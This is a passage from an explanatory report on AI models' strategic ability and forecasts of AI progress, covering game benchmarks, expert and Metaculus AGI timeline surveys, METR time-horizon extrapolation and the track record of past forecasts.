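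Astra did better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, which supports the reply, at least within a single game. But having a record of the past isn't enough. o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe within one chat, even though all its earlier losses were still in the context. Guo and colleagues' agents also gained little from their notes. These were weaker or unnamed models, so a stronger model might have made better use of the same notes.

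Memory can also do harm. One commenter switched it off when using models to write code, fearing that a misunderstanding in one chat would spoil the next. This worry has some basis, since Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors.

Developers could instead let a model's internal numbers change as people use it. That would address the problem more directly, but current training methods usually need far more examples than a person does. A firm facing a new rival may see only a few of that rival's moves before it has to respond.

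### What would count against each argument

Most of the premises are empirical, though nobody seems to have run the most informative tests.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Models do worse on rare patterns than on equally hard common ones | Empirical | Current models do equally well on both, for example when shifting letters by 2 places and by 13 |
| This bias puts breakthrough ideas out of reach | Empirical | A model trained only on text from before a breakthrough proposes it |
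| Strategic breakthroughs contradict the consensus | Partly a definition | Depends on what counts as a breakthrough |
| Skills from checkable tasks don't carry over to other tasks | Empirical | Extra training on checkable tasks alone clearly improves a model's judgement of conceptual arguments |
| Strategic judgements provide too little feedback for training | Empirical, and varies by task | Training on delayed outcomes improves a model's advice on later decisions |
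| Models don't change with use | A fact about most current products | Developers release models that keep learning from what they encounter |
| Notes and long contexts can't make up for this | Empirical | An agent whose internal numbers stay fixed improves over a long series of matches as fast as people do |

The argument from architecture could be impossible to refute, depending on how critics define a breakthrough. If a model proposed a strategy that experts rejected and that then succeeded, a critic could still call it a recombination of familiar parts. But the iPhone also combined touchscreens, glass and an existing operating system. For a fair test, critics would have to define a breakthrough before they see the model's answer.

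## What do forecasts say about how long it will last?

Forecasters mostly predict when AI will match people at everything, or at one kind of work such as programming. A few of their predictions are about learning to play a game, which is much closer to handling an unfamiliar strategic problem.

### Two predictions about games

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, published predictions for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80 percent chance of playing Pokémon, or a game about as hard, at least as well as an average ten-year-old. She gave it only about a 20 percent chance of matching a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a then-unreleased card game about fighting monsters. Both predictions are for a model with a general-purpose harness and no special training on the game. For Slay the Spire 2, the model also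 can't have read guides to the game, but it gets some time to learn, as a person would.

In a second Planned Obsolescence post in August, Cotra scored the predictions and judged that the one about Pokémon had come true. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is close to the time a ten-year-old would need.

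Cotra judged that no model had yet met the Slay the Spire 2 prediction, which has a deadline of December 31. In one project, agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. They also used a harness built for the game, which her conditions don't allow. In August, she described the target as a top player with 50 hours of practice, whereas in January she had written only "a top player". The new wording is more precise and probably easier to satisfy.

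These two results don't clearly show the gap, because the difference between them could be due to difficulty alone. One prediction was about playing at the level of a child and the other at the level of an expert. The games also differ in familiarity. Pokémon Red came out in 1996, and the internet is full of guides to it, while Cotra chose the second Slay the Spire because models could have memorized a lot about the first. Neither game tests much opponent modelling, because the computer controls the enemies.

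Cotra's other predictions fit the idea that AI improves faster on tasks with checkable answers. She found that AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and only roughly on track in organizing events. It was unclear whether an AI could yet arrange a child's birthday party, and none had come close to planning a wedding, which involves going back and forth with caterers and photographers. She notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

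One of her predictions does cover real-world strategy. In January, she gave a 5 percent chance that by the end of the year an AI would outperform the leading expert in every field, including statecraft and entrepreneurship, using similar amounts of time and money. Because the AI would have to win in every field, we can infer little from the low figure about any one of them.

### Ten minutes with a new game

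AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In one question, it asks them when AI will be able to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice, after playing it for less than ten minutes. The game may be difficult, and the system may have trained on other games. A task counts as feasible once a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to.

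*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. Respondents gave this task at least an even chance of becoming feasible by 2033. They expected it later than most of the survey's 39 tasks, after winning the World Series of Poker and just before writing a bestselling novel. Compared with the 2022 survey, the typical answer moved about 2.4 years earlier, but the margin of error runs from 1.5 years later to 6.3 years earlier, so expectations may not have changed.

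GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model can now do this for small turn-based games. They don't settle the survey question, because it covers games chosen at random from all computer games, many of which run in real time. Models also still did badly in February at AI GameStore's imitations of popular games.

### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of general AI are only indirect evidence about strategy, and they differ greatly in what they ask. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the spring of 2026, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. (A median estimate is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of having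 happened.)

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. The weaker version requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on two exams, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within about 100 hours of play. The stronger version adds tasks such as assembling a model car. In February 2026, the median forecasts were February 2028 for the weaker version and July 2033 for the stronger one, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026). By late July, the weaker version's median had moved later, to August 2028, and the stronger version's had moved earlier, to October 2032, according to Metaculus's list of questions.

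In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

The two most cautious sources report surveys of large panels. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the fourth AI Impacts survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024 but which was not published until September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events.

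| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes a Turing test and two exams, and learns an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | As above but harder, with some physical work | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI is intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
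| AI Impacts survey, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

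The last two rows assume that AGI will exist before 2100. The expert panel's median estimate is an 80 percent chance that AGI, as judged by most panelists, will exist before 2100. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent.

Wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the forecasts for the two in the AI Impacts survey are 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues also found in 2023 that the form of the question had a large effect. Respondents who had to name a year for a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task gave answers that averaged 17 years away. When respondents instead had to give a probability for specified years, their answers implied 34 years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the calculation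 also involves choices, because analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

But people also disagree when they answer the same question. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the other respondents did. A poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, used a definition of AGI that includes tasks a system was not trained for. About 22 percent said such a system already exists, and another 24 percent expected one within two years. About 52 percent thought reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the definition is closer to non-formulaic tasks than most definitions are.

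A panel's figure may also not be a probability of the event. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance, but a commenter objected that this misreports the answers. The question asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best description. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 percent for the rapid scenario if they expected 23 percent of panelists to pick it.

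Sceptics tend to give later dates or none. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. Ruthenis doubts that language models will reach AGI.

The definition of an automated coder covers only software, so one could arrive while models still give poor advice about a rival's price cut. The later dates are for machines that can do every task better than people. That would include strategic work, so these dates are also estimates of when models will have caught up with people at strategy. Even then, models might do worse on new games than on familiar ones, as people do.

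### METR's time horizon

Many of the earlier dates rely partly on measurements by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person who is new to the project. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long such a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success rise by 60 percent each time the task length halves. Its odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 1.6 to 1 at 8 hours, about 2.6 to 1 at 4 hours, and about 4.1 to 1 at 2 hours, or a success rate of about 80 percent. So its 80 percent horizon is only about 2 hours, and that figure is more relevant to someone who needs reliable work.

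When Cotra made her predictions in January, the longest 50 percent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time needed to reach a given length is

time = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

Growth from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months. At that rate, the growth would take 13 months, until about June 2027. At seven months per doubling, the average rate from 2019 to 2025, it would take 23 months, until about April 2028.

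The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects slower growth. In April 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. A four-month doubling time would give about 6.4 hours. Both groups on the panel, experts and superforecasters, also expected progress to slow, the experts by a great deal. A seven-month doubling time would lead to eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the experts' was 2030.

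The AI Futures Project also extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is currently 2, but the evidence he weighs ranges from 1.04, in a METR study, to 4, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The forecast depends heavily on this starting value. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an automated coder requires an uplift of 9 and that uplift minus 1 doubles every six months. Starting from an uplift of 2, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 8, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. Starting from 1.2, it takes 32 months, and starting from 4, it takes less than nine months.

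### Why strategy doesn't follow from the same curve

METR's tasks have checkable results and seldom involve an opponent, while much of the difficulty in strategy comes from opponents and from results that are hard to check. A model working on software can usually run its code, see what fails and try again, but a firm that has cut its prices can't start over with a rival that hasn't seen the cut.

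The length of a task is also a poor guide to how hard it is strategically. Fable finished a Pokémon game that takes people dozens of hours, while Astra's failed bluffs against Llama in GENSTRAT each took place within a single deal of cards. A model that can work for longer doesn't necessarily know more about its opponent. Other strategic questions, such as which of several equilibria is fairest, have no natural length, because a person could spend five minutes or a career on them.

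Even for software, the extrapolation starts from an uncertain value. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Cotra pointed out in January that measuring even 24 hours accurately would require new tasks. If Mythos Preview's true horizon in May was 32 hours, models would reach 160 hours one doubling sooner, in nine months instead of 13.

A similar curve for strategy would require problems of many levels of difficulty, human results on each, and an agreed way to score them. GENSTRAT supplies part of this by measuring the complexity of its games, but it has no human players. A series of such results over several years would show whether strategic ability grows steadily. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not, as they hardly moved for four months and then rose from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in less than two months.

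### How earlier forecasts turned out

The oldest large set of forecasts comes from the first AI Impacts survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In 2016, 352 researchers gave 20 of 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

Rethink Priorities scored these forecasts a few years later with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, slightly better than guessing and the same as someone who says 70 percent every time and is right 70 percent of the time.

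The score also depended on judgement. It was 0.19 until the person scoring the forecasts reconsidered two milestones: playing StarCraft and explaining a program's moves in a computer game.

A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the survey's forecast dates with the years when AI reached each milestone. The forecast for winning the World Series of Poker, 2019, was exactly right. But a specialized poker program did it, not a language model, so an accurate forecast about AI doesn't always tell us about the systems people now use.

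Another milestone was giving good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as what causes birth rates to fall as countries get richer. Researchers in the survey expected this in 2026, and Asterisk dates it to 2022. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, researchers still placed it in the future, but they could only answer in years from now and had no way to record a date in the past. People may also disagree about whether a forecast has come true when nobody can check an answer against a known result.

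Many of the 2016 dates proved too early. In the 2025 journal version of the later survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks across editions of the survey. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. They also gave later dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop workers. The 2016 forecast for truck drivers was 2027.

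At least one forecast about a strategic game was too slow. Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* had AI reaching the level of human experts at Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at a human level by 2022. Kokotajlo revisits the story in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, where the interviewer notes that many of its predictions came true and some did not.

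He and others then wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. These dates belong to one detailed story and needn't match its writers' median forecasts. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder alone was late 2029, though he then brought it forward by more than a year. Another fast forecast, from Anthropic, is nearly due. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the company as expecting systems in late 2026 or early 2027 that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

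Forecasts made one year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey of 421 people and found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks related to AI research. The participants aren't typical of the public or of AI researchers, since half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

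Cotra took part and was too optimistic about almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2 to 24 percent roughly a week after she made her prediction. For 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by December, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low.

Experts and superforecasters also expected too little progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

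Forecasters have therefore erred in both directions, often expecting progress too late on tests with clear answers and too early on jobs in the physical world. This pattern is a reason to doubt forecasts that models will take a long time to beat people at new games with fixed rules. It gives much less support to forecasts of early success in business strategy, where a model's advice has to work in a market that no one can reset.

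### Forecasting the gap itself

None of these forecasts is about the gap between models' performance on routine and non-formulaic strategic tasks. We can't infer from forecasts of general ability whether that gap will narrow, because models could improve equally on both kinds of task.

Cotra's pair of predictions comes closest to forecasting the gap, because one is about an old, well-documented game and the other is about a new one. For the pair to forecast the gap, both predictions would need to specify the same level of skill, and the two games would need to be about equally hard for people.

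Relying on any single game is also risky. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* points out that chess proved unexpectedly easy for computers compared with the reasoning it was once supposed to test. A model might likewise master Slay the Spire 2 through long practice and remain poor at the next new game. A better question would use games that nobody has seen when the forecast is made. For example, forecasters could predict whether, by the end of 2027, the best model will come as close to perfect play in newly generated card games as in familiar ones of equal complexity, with the same harness and thinking budget.

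Questions without a checkable answer need a different measure, and Cooper and colleagues' ratings of arguments could provide one. In 2025, the human raters' scores were still closer to each other than to GPT-5's. Forecasters could predict when a model's scores on new texts will be as close to one human rater's as another human rater's are, and anyone could check that prediction.
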